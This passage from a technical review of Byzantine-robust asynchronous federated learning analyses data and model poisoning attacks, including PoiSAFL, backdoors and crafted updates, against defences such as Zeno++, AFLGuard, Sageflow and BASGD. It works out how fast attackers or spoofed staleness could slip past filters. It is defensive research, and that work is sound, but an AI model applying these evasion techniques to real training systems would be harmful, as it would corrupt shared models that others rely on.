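Fast clients also fill more places in a buffer, so buffering does not correct the imbalance. *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* uses the term "heterogeneity amplification" for the resulting drift of the global model towards the fast clients' data, which occurs whether the server applies updates one at a time or in batches.

Dahan and Levy conclude that the malicious share of updates should be limited, rather than the malicious share of clients. Their guarantee requires the malicious share of updates to stay below one half throughout training. The two shares can differ widely. In one of their tests, workers numbered 1 to 17 had upload probabilities proportional to the squares of their numbers. Eight of the workers, nearly half, were malicious, but they sent only 30% or 40% of the updates. With the same upload probabilities, an attacker who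 controlled just the four workers most likely to upload would send 54%.

A malicious client can be among the fastest to upload even on slow hardware, because it doesn't have to do the training. Damaskinos and colleagues prove that if honest clients' delays have no limit and the server accepts any number of consecutive gradients from one client, no algorithm can withstand even a single Byzantine client. That client can keep uploading while the others are still computing, so its gradients alone can determine how the model changes.

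### Twelve attackers among 60 clients

PoiSAFL, an attack on semi-asynchronous training, uses both effects. In Pang and colleagues' standard setting, 60 clients have training times spread evenly over one to six units, and the server aggregates once per unit. The attacker controls 12 clients and has each upload in every unit. Pang and colleagues don't report what share of the updates this gives the attacker, but we can estimate it with simple arithmetic.

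If the training times are whole numbers, with ten clients at each, and the attacker takes over two clients from each group, eight honest clients remain at each speed. The usual remedy for staleness is to weight each update by the inverse of its staleness, which Pang and colleagues count from 1 for the fastest clients to 6 for the slowest.

| Training time | Honest updates per unit | Their total weight |
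|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| All honest clients | 19.6 | 11.9 |
| 12 attackers | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The attackers are 20% of the clients, but they send 12/(12 + 19.6) = 38% of the updates in an average buffer. Staleness weighting increases their share of the total weight to 12/(12 + 11.9) = 50%, because it discounts old updates and the attackers' updates are always fresh.

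An ordinary median ignores these weights, so the relevant share for the median is the attackers' 38% of the updates. If they all send very low values for some parameter, the median of the buffer falls to about the 19th percentile of the honest values. With only 20% of the updates, they would pull it down to the 37th or 38th. If the honest values are normally distributed, the median shifts by 0.87 standard deviations instead of 0.32. Delay also increases the standard deviation, so the two effects multiply.

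Some buffers can also contain a larger share of malicious updates than the average. If all 60 clients start together and their training times never vary, only the fastest clients report in 16 of every 60 rounds. The buffer then contains 12 malicious updates and eight honest ones, so the attackers control the median. Staggered starting times would make the mix more even from round to round. Pang and colleagues do not give the composition of individual buffers, so it isn't clear how often this happened in their tests.

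### Harmful models that look merely late

PoiSAFL exploits the server's tolerance for outdated models. A semi-asynchronous server has to accept models from its slowest honest clients, although these have a higher loss than current models and lie farther from the global model. The attacker uses old models that its own clients trained honestly some rounds earlier to estimate how large the loss and distance can be. It then makes its models as harmful as it can while keeping both roughly within that range.

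Because the malicious models also learn partly from real data, their predictions remain confident, which helps them evade defences that reject models whose predictions look random. The attacker does not need to see honest clients' updates or know which defence the server uses. It pushes in a similar direction in every round, so small effects accumulate, as they did in Fang and colleagues' attacks on synchronous training.

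Pang and colleagues started the attack at round 100 of 150 on Fashion-MNIST. The next table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, with IID data. AFLGuard and Sageflow check updates against a trusted dataset, and FLARE compares how clients' models represent data in their next-to-last layer. The "crafted" column shows the most damaging of four older attacks designed to evade defences.

| Defence | Label flipping | Sign reversal | Crafted, strongest of four | PoiSAFL |
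|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.1 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 58.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.1 | 2.1 | 11.8 | 36.2 |
| Norm clipping | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 12.7 |
| FLARE | 21.8 | 0.9 | 21.3 | 22.9 |
| AFLGuard | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| Sageflow | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 28.2 |

Accuracy without an attack was 89–90% in every row. AFLGuard stopped all the older attacks almost completely, but PoiSAFL still reduced accuracy under it by 17.6 points. When the attacker knew the type of defence and dropped the precautions that weren't needed against it, the loss grew to 38 points under AFLGuard and to 79 points under the median and Sageflow, enough to reduce a ten-class model to the level of guessing.

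FLARE is the only defence against which older attacks sometimes did more damage than PoiSAFL, though they did not on this dataset. On CIFAR-10, PoiSAFL lowered FLARE's accuracy by 21.6 points, while the strongest older attack lowered it by 46.5 and label flipping by 44.6. Some older attacks also did more damage than PoiSAFL on a set of German traffic signs. Pang and colleagues explain that PoiSAFL controls the distance between whole models but not the similarity in the one layer that FLARE inspects. With the median as the defence, label flipping lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, so FLARE was a much worse choice than the median against one of the simplest attacks.

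PoiSAFL's lead was also sometimes tiny. On Fashion-MNIST with uneven data, Fang and colleagues' attack did 22.2 points of damage to the trimmed mean, and PoiSAFL did 22.3. Pang and colleagues find that uneven data generally helps the attacker, but the pattern varies between defences. Under norm clipping, uneven data raised PoiSAFL's damage on Fashion-MNIST from 12.7 to 78.5 points but lowered it on the traffic signs from 23.2 to 11.6.

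### How much of the damage came from speed

The comparison with older attacks somewhat favoured PoiSAFL, because its clients uploaded in every round while the clients running the older attacks kept their ordinary speeds. Pang and colleagues give this as a common reason for the older attacks' weak results. By the same arithmetic as before, 12 malicious clients of mixed speeds would send about 20% of the updates, and would have about 20% of the weight if the server discounted old updates. PoiSAFL's clients had nearly twice that share of the updates in each buffer and two and a half times that share of the weight.

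Other results suggest that speed was not the whole explanation. Pang and colleagues also ran the attacks with up to 40% of the clients malicious. With 40% malicious, attackers with ordinary speeds would supply about 40% of each buffer, slightly more than PoiSAFL's malicious clients supply when they make up 20% of the network. Label flipping and two of the crafted attacks still did little damage under AFLGuard and Sageflow.

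The researchers also disabled parts of PoiSAFL one at a time. Without the step that keeps the loss low, the attack had a negligible effect under Sageflow, and without the limit on distance it had little effect under AFLGuard. If these versions kept the same upload schedule, as seems likely, speed alone was not enough to defeat either defence. There is no comparable evidence for the median, and its drop of 58.8 points could be due in large part to the extra uploads. Letting the older attacks upload in every round would show how much the extra uploads contributed.

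The experiment on staleness has a similar complication. Pang and colleagues changed the maximum staleness from 6 to 3 and to 9, and found that PoiSAFL did more damage when the maximum was larger. They attribute this to the greater variety among honest models, which gives the attacker more room. But if they changed the maximum by spreading training times over three or nine units, the honest clients' upload rates changed as well:

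| Maximum staleness | Attackers' share of updates | Attackers' share with staleness weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 36% |
| 6 | 38% | 50% |
| 9 | 44% | 59% |

When honest clients are slower, the attacker can hide more easily and also fills a larger share of the buffer, and the experiment cannot separate these two effects. They would usually occur together in a real network too, so in practice tolerating slower clients still makes this attack stronger.

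Pang and colleagues also argue that slow attackers are more dangerous in semi-asynchronous training than in asynchronous training. They had the slowest 20% of clients flip labels or reverse signs, without speeding those clients up, and found more damage in the semi-asynchronous system. They say this is because buffering gives slow clients more chances to take part over the same number of global rounds.

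However, the two systems count rounds differently. With training times of one to six units, 60 clients send about 24.5 updates per unit. An asynchronous server that counts every update as a round completes 50 rounds in about two units, while a server that aggregates once per unit needs 50 units. A client that takes six units to train uploads at most once in two units and about eight times in 50. Yet the slowest 12 clients send about 8% of all updates in both systems. If the timings matched those of the main tests, the result may be due more to the length of the attack than to the buffer. A comparison over equal time, or an equal number of updates, would be more informative.

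### What limits on participation would do and cost

PoiSAFL depends partly on malicious clients uploading in every round, so Pang and colleagues suggest limiting how many of them can take part in each round. Because the server doesn't know which clients are malicious, they propose that it pick some updates at random from each staleness level. In the example, the lowest level contains all 12 attackers and the eight fastest honest clients. If the server takes one update from each of the six levels, the attackers supply an average of 0.6 of the six updates, or 10%.

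In a clean network with the same speeds, the limit would make the server discard about three quarters of the updates, and Pang and colleagues expect a significant loss of performance when nobody is attacking. The limit also depends on knowing each update's true staleness. If attackers could upload in every unit and claim any staleness, they could put two attackers at each of the six levels and outnumber the few honest updates at the slow end. Their average share would then be 44%, more than with no limit. A server that records which model it sent to whom, and accepts one update per model sent, would return their share to 20%.

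The server can also choose clients without regard to speed. In *Achieving Linear Speedup in Asynchronous Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Clients* (2024), it picks clients uniformly at random in each round and collects an update from those that have one ready. Suppose each client in the example has a one-in-six chance of being selected per unit and holds its finished update until then. The attackers' share falls from 38% to about 25%. It stays above 20% because slow honest clients are sometimes still training when the server selects them. However, the server now receives about eight updates per unit instead of 32. Average staleness also rises from 1 to 6 for the fastest honest clients and from 6 to 11 for the slowest, which makes poisoned updates harder to tell from honest ones.

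Damaskinos and colleagues' defence, Kardam, includes a stricter limit. Its frequency filter accepts a new gradient only if that gradient and the last 2f accepted ones all come from different clients, where f is the assumed number of Byzantine clients. This guarantees an honest majority among any 2f + 1 consecutive accepted gradients and prevents a single client from flooding the server. However, attackers can still exceed their share of the population. With f = 12, they could supply 12 of every 25 accepted gradients, or 48%, which is more than PoiSAFL's clients managed in the example without any limit.

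The researchers themselves leave open whether the filter is too harsh. Yang and Li (2020), in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, measured its cost with 30 workers, three of them malicious:

| Assumed number of malicious workers | Honest gradients rejected | Malicious gradients rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 11% |
| 8 | 28% | 28% |
| 14 | 85% | 85% |

The filter affected honest and malicious workers equally. The experiment did not fairly test whether it can stop malicious workers from flooding the server, because they sent exactly 10% of the gradients, in proportion to their numbers. The filter still discarded honest work. With f = 14, any 29 consecutive accepted gradients must come from 29 different workers out of 30, so the server again has to wait for nearly all of them.

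A server can change the weights of updates instead of rejecting them. *FedStaleWeight* (2024), a method designed for fairness, keeps a running average of each client's staleness and gives more weight to clients that are usually late, the opposite of the common discount. In the example, a client that uploads a sixth as often gets six times the weight per update, so every client has equal influence in the long run and the attackers' share returns to 20%. But the oldest updates, among which an attacker can hide, now count the most. The weights also depend on a version number that the client sends with its update. If the 12 attackers kept uploading in every unit but reported version numbers that made them look like the slowest clients, they would hold 60% of the weight.

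*Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* proposes ACE, in which the server stores the latest update from every client and averages all of them each time a new one arrives. This again gives every client equal influence, whatever its speed. For a model with 10 million parameters at four bytes each, storing the updates takes 2.4 gigabytes for 60 clients and 40 terabytes for a million. A plain average of stored updates is no more robust than any other average. A poisoned update stays in the average and affects every step until the client sends another, so an attacker can be slow without losing influence.

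Dahan and Levy deliberately give more weight to workers that have sent more updates, because these have processed more data. Their weighted rules were consistently more accurate under attack than unweighted ones. In the test with 17 workers, the eight malicious ones made up 47% of the workers but sent at most 40% of the updates, so the weighting reduced their influence. The same weighting would increase the influence of fast attackers. Where a limit holds attackers to their share of the client population, they can still increase that share by registering more fake clients. Wang et al. (2025), in *FedHAN*, designed a defence specifically for semi-asynchronous training, but PoiSAFL's tests covered only defences from synchronous and asynchronous designs.

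## Judging updates against a trusted dataset

The three defences in this section, Zeno++, AFLGuard and Sageflow, give the server a small clean dataset so that it can judge even an update that arrives alone. The server uses this trusted dataset to work out what a useful update should look like, then rejects or discounts updates that fail the comparison. Attackers cannot shift this standard by outnumbering honest clients, because it does not come from the clients. It can still be wrong if the server's data are unrepresentative or its calculations are out of date.

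### Estimated loss reduction in Zeno++

The most direct check is to try an update on the trusted data and see whether the loss falls. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2020), in *Zeno++*, turn this into a score. If x is the current model, g the update, γ the learning rate and f_s the average loss on a random batch of trusted examples, the score is

f_s(x) − f_s(x − γg) − ρ‖g‖²

The first two terms give the reduction in loss, and the third, weighted by ρ, penalizes the size of the update. The server accepts the update if the score is at least −γε, where ε is a small tolerance.

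Computing two losses for every arriving update is slow. Zeno++ therefore estimates the reduction from v, the gradient of the loss on the trusted data, and accepts the update if

γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε

where ⟨v, g⟩ is the dot product, which is positive when the two vectors point in broadly the same direction. Before the test, the server rescales g to the length of v, so a client gains nothing by sending a huge update. The server stores the model, the trusted data and v, which it recomputes in the background, for example after every k updates. It does not need to know who sent an update or how stale it is.

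After the rescaling, an update g passes if its angle θ to the reference v satisfies cos θ ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖². With the settings that Xie and colleagues used for images (γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002, ε = 0.1), the limit is −0.08 when v has length 1, so an update slightly past a right angle to v still passes. If v is shorter than about 0.31, every update passes, even one that points the opposite way, although the rescaling keeps such a step short.

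Xie and colleagues prove a bound for any number of Byzantine clients and any client delay. For losses F that satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which rules out flat regions away from the minimum F*, the expected excess loss after T accepted updates is at most

(1 − α√γ)^T · [F(x₀) − F*] + (√γ/α) · O(k²V₁ + V₃ + ε)

Here α is a constant linked to ρ, V₁ is an upper bound on the squared length of the gradients, and V₃ is an upper bound on the expected squared difference between the server's gradient and the true one. The first term fades as training continues, but the second remains. It grows with the mismatch between the trusted data and the clients' data (V₃) and with the square of the server's delay (k²). The bound counts only accepted updates, so it does not limit how long the server may have to wait for one.

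In the researchers' tests on CIFAR-10, the server held 2,500 trusted images, and some of the ten clients reversed their gradients and multiplied them by ten. With four attackers, Zeno++ trained slightly more slowly than an undefended network with no attackers. With eight, it still made reasonable progress, while undefended training and Kardam failed. Training on the trusted images alone worked badly, so the clients' updates helped. But the filter rejected 47% to 61% of honest updates, even though the researchers had divided the images among the clients at random. On a language-modelling task, it rejected about 10%.

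### Distance from the server's update in AFLGuard

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, check an update's direction and length together. The server computes its own update, g_s, from the trusted dataset and accepts a client's update g_i only if

‖g_i − g_s‖ ≤ λ‖g_s‖

The accepted updates therefore lie in a circle (or its equivalent in more dimensions) centred on g_s, with a radius of λ times the length of g_s. If an update fails, the server leaves the model unchanged and sends the client the current version. The server needs to store only the model, the trusted data, g_s and λ.

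Suppose that g_s = (3, 4) and λ = 1.5 in a model with two parameters. The length of g_s is 5, so the limit is 1.5 × 5 = 7.5. If a client sends (6, 0), its update differs from g_s by (3, −4), a distance of 5, and the server accepts it. If a client sends (−3, −4), its update differs by (−6, −8), a distance of 10, and the server rejects it. The next table adds three more updates and compares AFLGuard with the simplified version of Zeno++ that Fang and colleagues describe, which accepts any update with a positive cosine.

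| Client's update | Distance from g_s | AFLGuard | Cosine with g_s | Simplified Zeno++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 5.0 | accepts | 0.60 | accepts, shortened to (5, 0) |
| (−3, −4) | 10.0 | rejects | −1 | rejects |
| (9, 12) | 10.0 | rejects | 1 | accepts, shortened to (3, 4) |
| (2, −2) | 6.1 | accepts | −0.14 | rejects |
| (−1.5, −2) | 7.5 | accepts | −1 | rejects |

The last row shows a gap in the test. Whenever λ is greater than 1, the circle includes some updates that point directly away from g_s. With λ = 1.5, these opposing updates can be up to half as long as g_s, and with λ = 1.8, up to four fifths as long. Fang and colleagues used these two values of λ in their experiments.

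Their theorem covers any number of malicious clients. If w* is the best possible model, then with high probability

‖w_t − w*‖ ≤ (1 − q)^t · ‖w₀ − w*‖ + 4ηΓ(λ + 1)/q

where η is the learning rate, q depends on η, λ and the shape of the loss, and Γ shrinks with the square root of the number of trusted examples. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, IID clients, trusted data from the same distribution and a server update with no delay.

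The bound is useful only if q is positive, which requires λ to be less than 1. When λ is 1 or more, an update of zero passes, because its distance from g_s is ‖g_s‖. If every client were malicious, they could all send zeros forever and stop the model from learning. The experiments use values of λ that are 1 or more, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

The filter and an honest majority together probably protected the model in those experiments. If every honest client sends g_s and 20% of the updates are −0.5g_s, the average update is (0.8 − 0.1)g_s = 0.7g_s, so training slows but continues in the right direction. By the same rough calculation, attackers would need to send two thirds of the updates to halt training with λ = 1.5, and 56% with λ = 1.8. Fast attackers can send that share of the updates while making up a smaller share of the clients.

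### AFLGuard's results in 2022

Fang and colleagues' main test on MNIST had 100 clients with uneven data, 20 of them malicious. The server had 100 trusted images, half of which showed the same digit. The adaptive attack applied the 2019 method for crafting updates against Krum and the median to AFLGuard's acceptance rule. BASGD, a competing defence, uses a median to combine buffered updates. The error rates were as follows.

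| Attack | No defence | Kardam | BASGD | Zeno++ | AFLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Label flipping | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Random noise | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gradient reversed and enlarged | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Adaptive | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Both methods with trusted data stayed close to the error of an unattacked network, while the adaptive attack made the others no better than random guessing. A model trained only on the 100 trusted images had an error of 0.21, so most of AFLGuard's improvement on that figure came from the clients. AFLGuard also stayed accurate when 45% of the clients were malicious. Its lead over Zeno++ was much wider on CIFAR-10, where its error under the adaptive attack was 0.36 and Zeno++'s was 0.82.

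Besides the 100 trusted images, Fang and colleagues used a separate set of 200 clean examples to choose AFLGuard's λ. They drew these from the clients' overall data, which for MNIST meant 20 of each digit. The choice matters because λ = 0.5 made the server reject many honest updates, while λ = 5 let the stronger attacks through. A server that had 200 representative examples could have used them as its trusted dataset.

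Later attacks did more damage to AFLGuard. PoiSAFL cut its accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 17.6 points. In 2026, Gao and colleagues tested it on the same dataset under a different adaptive attack and measured an error of 0.35, compared with 0.21 in the 2022 AFLGuard paper.

### Entropy and loss in Sageflow

Sageflow, by Park, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Sageflow*, is semi-asynchronous. The server combines the models that have arrived at fixed intervals and keeps late ones for the next aggregation. Each aggregation has four steps:

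1. The server groups the models by the version of the global model that the clients started from, so that all models in a group are equally stale.
2. It runs each model on its n trusted examples and measures how uncertain the predictions are. If P_q(x_j) is the probability that the model gives to class q for example x_j, the average entropy is −(1/n) Σ_j Σ_q P_q(x_j) log P_q(x_j). The server drops any model whose entropy reaches a threshold.
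3. It averages the remaining models in each group, with weights proportional to m/L^δ, where m is the client's number of training examples, L is the model's loss on the trusted data and δ is usually 1.
4. It combines the group averages, with weights proportional to M/s^a, where M is the amount of data behind the group, s is its staleness counted from 1, and a sets how strongly staleness counts. It then moves the global model part of the way towards the result.

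Entropy and loss detect different attacks. In one test, attackers multiplied their models' parameters by −0.1. The resulting models give all classes similar probabilities, so their entropy is close to the maximum, which is about 2.3 for ten classes. The usual entropy threshold of 1 excludes them, but their loss does not reliably distinguish them from honest models trained on only two classes. A model trained on flipped labels gives high probabilities to the wrong classes, so its entropy is low but its loss is high. The high loss reduces its weight, and with δ = 1, a model with ten times the loss of another gets a tenth of the weight.

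Park and colleagues prove that, for strongly convex losses, the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss shrinks towards a limit. This limit contains one term for staleness and another, Ω, for the weighted excess loss of malicious models that survive the filter. The theorem shows that a smaller Ω gives a better model, but not how large an attacker can make Ω.

In the Sageflow tests, each of 100 clients held two classes of images and could be up to two rounds late. With 20% of participants malicious, Sageflow reached about 85% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, whether the attackers shrank and reversed their models or flipped their labels. The same grouping with a geometric median, which needs no trusted data, reached 74% against the reversed models and 84% against the flipped labels, so the trusted data made a large difference only against the reversed models. Against a backdoor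 planted with enlarged updates, Sageflow held the attack success rate to 4%, while the geometric median let it reach almost 100%.

Sageflow still depends partly on an honest majority. In a synchronous test, accuracy under label flipping held up with 40% attackers but fell with 50%, because discounted models still count. Attackers can also exploit the grouping by choosing to submit late, since the loss weights apply only within a group. Suppose eight honest models arrive on time and two poisoned ones arrive a round late, with equal data and a = 0.5. If the poisoned models pass the entropy filter, they get all the weight of their own group, which is about 15% of the total. If all ten models were in a single group and the poisoned ones had ten times the loss of the honest ones, the poisoned models would get about 2%.

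Sageflow conflicts with secure aggregation because the server must see each individual model to compute its entropy and loss. Park and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

### Where clean data come from

Xie and colleagues suggest that the trusted dataset could come from the validation data that machine-learning projects normally set aside, from a trusted third party, or from trusted clients who upload examples with added noise. Fang and colleagues give the example of Google collecting text from its employees to protect Gboard. Park and colleagues point to public medical images. They tested Sageflow on a small chest X-ray task in which the server had only 15 images, five for each of three diagnoses.

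Other researchers doubt that this is practical. *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) describes such data as difficult to obtain in large distributed systems, and Gao and colleagues argue that a server rarely has data that closely match its clients'. The approach is still used, however. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a defence, outside the asynchronous setting, that relies on a small dataset the server keeps separate from the clients' data and can clean with existing techniques.

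Finding representative data for the trusted dataset is harder than finding enough data. AFLGuard worked with 100 examples on MNIST. Sageflow worked on Fashion-MNIST when the server held 1% of the training set, or 600 images, but became less robust with 0.03%, or 18 images. Representative data are especially hard to find for private messages or medical records, the kinds of data that lead people to choose federated learning. In Park and colleagues' test of dataset size, every client sent the server some of its own examples. In a real network, this would give up some privacy and let attackers contribute to the data meant to expose them. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that AFLGuard may fail if the trusted dataset is poisoned.

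### When the trusted data do not match

Fang and colleagues measured the effect of unrepresentative data by drawing a growing share of the 100 trusted images from a single class. On MNIST, where a balanced set has 10% from each class, the error rates were:

| Share from one class | Zeno++, no attack | Zeno++, adaptive attack | AFLGuard, no attack | AFLGuard, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
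| 10% | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

When 80% of the trusted images came from one class, Zeno++ misclassified more than half of the test images even with no attacker present, because it rejected honest updates that disagreed with a misleading reference. AFLGuard performed much better, probably because its circle is so wide. With λ = 1.5, it accepts moderate updates at any angle to g_s, including the (2, −2) in the earlier example. The same setting that helps it tolerate a poor reference therefore also lets it accept short reversed updates.

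AFLGuard did not tolerate unbalanced trusted data on every task. Its error under the adaptive attack rose from 0.05 with balanced trusted data to 0.54 when all the trusted data came from one class, on smartphone recordings of human movement. On images of colorectal cancer tissue, the same change raised the error from 0.29 to 0.62.

Sageflow was less sensitive in a milder test on Fashion-MNIST with late and malicious clients. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.6% when the classes in the trusted data became unbalanced. FLTrust, a synchronous method that weights clients by the angle between their updates and the server's, fell from 86.6% to 81.5% within the same grouping scheme. A skewed set of examples distorts entropy less than it distorts the direction of a gradient, because entropy measures only how confident a model is.

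Even a perfectly matched dataset contains no examples of an attacker's trigger. On CIFAR-10 with balanced trusted data, a backdoor succeeded 95% of the time against Zeno++, although the error on clean images was the same as without an attack. The same backdoor succeeded 1% of the time against AFLGuard. The malicious clients had enlarged their updates, and AFLGuard rejects updates that are too long, whereas Zeno++ shortens them and may then accept them. A backdoor is harder to stop when the updates aren't enlarged, and Sageflow only slowed one down.

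### When the reference is out of date

The server's reference can go stale, just as a client's update can. In the earlier one-parameter example, where the loss was (w − 3)², the gradient at w = 2.625 was −0.75. If a stale update pushes the model to w = 4.125, the correct gradient becomes +2.25. A server still using −0.75 as its reference would treat up-to-date honest updates as pointing the wrong way and favour updates that push the model farther from the minimum.

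The server does more work when it recomputes the reference more often. In Xie and colleagues' image tests, the server recomputed the reference on a batch of 128 examples every ten updates, an average of 12.8 gradients per update. Longer intervals slowed training in these tests. In the error bound for Zeno++, doubling the interval quadruples the term for server delay.

On MNIST, Fang and colleagues varied the interval between references from 10 to 200 updates. AFLGuard's error under attack stayed close to that of an unattacked network at every interval, but Zeno++ resisted the adaptive attack only up to an interval of 80. AFLGuard's result is striking because an interval of 200 allows only about ten references in a run of 2,000 updates. The easy task and the very small learning rate of 1/3,200 may partly explain it, since they make the right direction change slowly. AFLGuard's error was also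 almost the same for maximum client delays from 5 to 50.

### Honest clients with rare data

A server that judges updates against a fixed trusted dataset tends to reject the same clients repeatedly, those whose data differ most from that dataset. Random rejections, by contrast, would mainly waste time, because other clients could supply similar updates later.

In the two-parameter example, an honest client with unusual data might send (4, −4). AFLGuard rejects this update because it is 8.1 away from g_s, but would accept one half as long in the same direction. Clients with rare data are likely to send long updates, like the unusual regions under SHFL. With λ = 1.5, AFLGuard rejects any update more than 2.5 times as long as g_s, whatever its direction. As the model learns the common cases in the trusted dataset, g_s gets shorter and this limit shrinks with it, while the updates from clients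 with rare data stay long. The server may then exclude these clients when most of what the model still has to learn is in their data.

Sageflow penalises such clients less abruptly. If a model trained on rare data has four times the loss of the others on the trusted examples, it gets a quarter of their weight. But Sageflow's entropy filter can exclude honest clients outright. When Park and colleagues lowered the filter's threshold from 1 to 0.3, the server removed so many clients that accuracy was poor.

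Here too, overall accuracy can hide the harm. If clients with rare data supply 2% of the test examples, a model that fails on all of those examples loses at most two percentage points of accuracy. Adding rare cases to the trusted dataset would help, but the server would first have to identify them, and in federated learning it cannot inspect the clients' data.

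## Comparing buffered updates without trusted data

A server without trusted data can still compare clients' updates with one another if it waits until it holds several. Waiting loses some of the speed gained from asynchronous training. A server that waits for 25 updates makes one new model in the time that a server that applies each update on arrival makes 25. Training slows by less than a factor of 25, however, because a step based on 25 updates is less noisy than a step based on one, and clients can keep training while the server waits.

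Fast attackers can fill more than their share of a buffer, so a defence that compares buffered updates without trusted data also has to control which updates it compares.

### One buffer per group of clients

BASGD, the method in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, does this by assigning each client to a fixed buffer. Yang and Li presented it at a conference in 2021 and extended it in a 2023 journal article. It works as follows:

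1. The server sets up B buffers and assigns client number s to buffer s mod B (the remainder when s is divided by B). With 15 clients and five buffers, each buffer serves three clients.
2. When a gradient arrives, the server adds it to the average in that client's buffer and immediately sends the client the latest model.
3. Once every buffer holds at least one gradient, the server applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the B averages. It then updates the model and empties the buffers.

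Suppose that, for one parameter, the five averages would be 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8 if every client were honest. Their median is 1.0. The first buffer's average comes from gradients of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. If the third client sends −20 instead of 1.1, that average drops to −6.0, and the work of the two honest clients is lost. The median of the five averages falls only to 0.9. A second attacker who does the same in the second buffer lowers the median to 0.8, which is still within the range of the honest averages. A third attacker, in the third buffer, lowers it to −6.0.

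A median over B buffers withstands (B − 1)/2 spoiled ones, rounded down, so five buffers can always tolerate two attackers. With three clients in each buffer, three attackers (a fifth of the clients) are enough to defeat the median if they are in different buffers, which happens 59% of the time when clients are assigned to buffers at random. Six attackers who fill two buffers do no more harm than two attackers in separate buffers.

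Uploading faster gives an attacker little advantage here, because all of a client's gradients are averaged in the same buffer and can spoil only that buffer. The server would need 25 buffers to be safe against the 12 fast attackers among 60 clients in Pang and colleagues' setup, however the attackers are spread across the buffers.

A buffer stalls if all its clients are offline, so BASGD also has a timer. If the server has not updated the model within a set interval, it empties the buffers and evenly distributes the responding clients among them. This can help fast attackers, because they always respond in time. If only six of the 15 clients have responded and three of those are attackers, the reassignment puts the attackers in three different buffers 80% of the time.

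### How many buffers to use

Using more buffers lets BASGD withstand more attackers, but the buffers take longer to fill. If each arriving gradient is equally likely to belong to any buffer, the server needs an average of 11 gradients to fill five buffers, 29 to fill ten and 95 to fill 25. BASGD is ordinary asynchronous training when it has a single buffer, and at the other extreme, one buffer per client, the server waits for every client unless the timer runs out.

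Yang and Li's convergence proof counts heavily delayed clients together with the attackers. A network with two attackers and three clients whose gradients exceed the staleness limit needs a rule that withstands five bad buffers. The median needs at least 11 buffers to do this.

In tests of BASGD on CIFAR-10 with 30 clients and no attack, accuracy fell somewhat as the number of buffers grew. With ten buffers and a trimmed mean, 160 passes over the data took 1,191 seconds, only slightly longer than the 1,172 seconds for ordinary asynchronous training. Clients never have to wait in BASGD, so the main drawback of buffering is that the server updates the model less often for the same amount of client work.

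In a test where three clients took ten times as long as the others, timer intervals between 0.1 and 10 seconds worked well. At 0.01 seconds the server emptied the buffers so often that it rarely updated the model, and at 100 seconds it left stalled buffers in place for too long.

BASGD stayed fairly accurate when three or six of the 30 clients either added noise to their gradients or reversed them and multiplied them by ten. Kardam lost much of its accuracy under the noise and failed to converge under the reversed gradients.

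### What local momentum adds

In the "A Little Is Enough" attack, the attackers send the mean of the honest gradients, shifted by a chosen number of standard deviations. The more the honest gradients vary, the farther the attackers can shift the result without standing out.

Local momentum reduces this variation. Each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

u ← μ · u + (1 − μ) · g

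where g is the new gradient and μ is usually 0.9. If the noise in successive gradients is independent, the standard deviation of u settles at √((1 − μ)/(1 + μ)) times that of a single gradient, or 23%. An attack that relies on this noise then has less than a quarter of the room.

Yang and Li found that momentum made BASGD considerably more accurate under "A Little Is Enough" and under *Fall of Empires*, an attack in which the attackers send a negative multiple of the honest mean. The exception was a test with three "A Little Is Enough" attackers, where the attack was too weak to show a difference between the methods. They also proved that, with IID data and suitable settings, the error bound for BASGD shrinks towards zero as training continues if momentum is used, but part of the bound remains if it is not.

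The proof does not extend to non-IID data, because momentum averages out random noise but not lasting differences between clients. For example, if a client has only pictures of shoes, its averaged updates will still reflect only shoes. Yang and Li call robustness in this setting an open problem, and in their own tests they gave every client a random, equal share of the data.

BASGD smooths out some differences by averaging within buffers, as Karimireddy and colleagues' buckets do. But the buckets change every round, while a client stays in the same buffer unless the timer runs out. If the clients in one buffer all have rare data, their average will be an outlier every time and the median will exclude it. BASGD also did poorly against stronger attacks in later tests with uneven data. Gao and colleagues measured an error of 0.90 on Fashion-MNIST under their adaptive attack, no better than guessing.

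### Comparing updates on the same model

BASGD's buffers mix gradients from different model versions, so staleness still drives honest values apart. Cox, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning*, avoid this with a defence called Catalyst, which compares only updates that clients computed on the same version. It adapts the clustering method of FLAME, a synchronous defence. For up to f malicious clients, it works like this:

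1. The server collects updates on the latest model and accepts only one per client for each version. Clients that have reported wait for the next version.
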